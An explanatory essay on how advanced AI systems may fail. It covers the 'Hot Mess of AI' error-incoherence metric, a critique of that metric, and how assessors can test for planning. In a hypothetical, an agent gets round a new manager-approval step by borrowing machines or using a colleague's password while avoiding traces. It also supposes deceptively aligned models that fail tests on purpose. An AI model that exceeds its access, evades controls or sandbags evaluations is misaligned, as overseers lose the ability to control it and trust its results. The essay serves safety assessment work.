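Some researchers expect advanced AI to fail more like an accident-prone organisation than like a determined adversary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They define

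error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, where error = bias² + variance,

with sums over all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means that a model's errors are completely consistent, and a score of 1 means that they are all due to variation.

The experiments usually used at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

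In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, as though they learned the goal sooner than how to pursue it consistently. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini also reduced variance, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

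Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than pursue a stable wrong goal. The best evidence is the link between longer attempts and incoherent errors. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more incoherent errors even though accuracy was similar.

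The result on model size is much weaker, because Graham and colleagues found a flaw in the score. On multiple-choice questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

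Suppose a small model answers ten questions 20 times each. On five, it is right 16 times. On the other five, it always gives the same wrong answer. It gives 20 unusual answers and 120 wrong ones, so its score is 20/120, or 0.17. A larger model is right 19 times on every question. It gives only 10 unusual answers, but those are its only wrong answers, so its score is 1. The larger model looks six times as incoherent even though its answers vary half as much.

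Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families, even on the hardest questions. This flaw matters less when comparing long and short attempts, because the two groups had similar accuracy.

People also disagree about what this implies for deliberate misbehaviour. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still be dangerous. One of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency across samples. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, maintained that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want.

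That seems true of a schemer that is acting on its goal, but a deceptively aligned system would answer test questions correctly until it expected to get away with something else, so its test answers would show no bias. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that bias could dominate where developers train for the wrong thing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

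Error-incoherence also doesn't distinguish planners from cached policies. Suppose a corridor closes and a robot that follows a stored table of actions drives into the same barrier every day. Its errors are coherent by this measure, although it isn't planning. A robot that plans with a map may still go wrong in a different way each time if its sensor is faulty.

### When a familiar route closes

Suppose a company uses an agent to run experiments. During training, more computing power nearly always led to better results, so the agent learned to acquire it. It usually gets extra machines through an online form that grants them automatically. Then the company starts requiring a manager to approve each request.

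A cached policy with no entry for this change keeps sending the form. It may fill the manager's inbox, but it gets no more machines. A planner looks for actions that would get it more machines now. It might write a better justification, borrow machines from another team, or use a colleague's password. It might also work out that the experiment can run on the machines it already has. Planning makes the agent's response more effective, and the agent's goals and inhibitions determine whether that response is harmful.

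An agent trained on thousands of companies would probably have met refused requests before, and its stored responses might include appealing to the manager, trying another team and looking for an unused account. The company would then see much the same behaviour from this agent as from one that plans. A stolen password does the same damage whether the agent predicted its usefulness or followed a rule about refusals.

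In many everyday cases, stored responses work nearly as well as planning, but small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose stored responses get past 95% of obstacles and a planner gets past 99%. The difference would be hard to notice over a single obstacle. If an agent has to get past 50 in a row, however, stored responses succeed in about 8% of attempts and the planner in about 60%. The difference is also likely to be larger when a security team chooses the obstacles, because the team can look for ones that were rare in training.

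An agent without foresight could try one response after another until something worked. That might be enough if failures had no consequences, but each failed login leaves a trace that the company can investigate. A planner can reject the risky options before trying them.

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, a greater variety of situations makes search worth learning. Broad training that gives an agent habits for nearly every closed route may therefore also make it a planner, so an assessor can't assume that the training produced only habits.

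### What a test result justifies

If a network gets past obstacles that its likely heuristics can't handle, and changing its internal plan changes what it does, a safety assessor should no longer rely on new obstacles to stop it, at least in that kind of task. For example, if the network can plan a way around a blocked software tool, a restriction that works only because the network hasn't seen it before is a poor safeguard.

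The result wouldn't show that the network has a harmful goal or that it models its overseers. The Sokoban network, for example, plans but is harmless. To support a claim about power-seeking, the assessor would need separate evidence for the other conditions Carlsmith lists, including evidence that planning drives behaviour in the situations that matter.

A negative result justifies weaker conclusions than a positive one. It may show that a particular method found no planning in the situations tested, which could make a small, narrowly trained system somewhat less worrying. But it gives almost no reassurance about goal misgeneralisation or incoherent failure, because neither needs planning.

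A negative test result is weak evidence that a model doesn't plan. Taufeeque and colleagues at first missed the rival plans in the Sokoban network, which is much smaller than a language model. A language model may keep its plan in the text it writes, where a probe of its activations won't find it. Another preference may override the plan, as in chess, or the test may be so familiar that the model can rely on habit instead of planning. A deceptively aligned planner would also have a reason to fail the test on purpose.

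The strength of a negative result depends on how many planners the test misses. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is as likely as not to plan, and the test wrongly flags 5% of systems that don't. If it detects 60% of planners, the probability of planning after a negative result is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 30%.

If it detects 95% of them, the probability falls to 5%. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for large language models.

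To find out, researchers would need to try the test on large models that they already know to be planners. For dangerous planning, they might use "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave. But Graham and colleagues found that several of these are poor substitutes for a coherent adversary. One model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers to a request to describe itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless training data restored consistency in two other fine-tuned models, so better model organisms may be possible.
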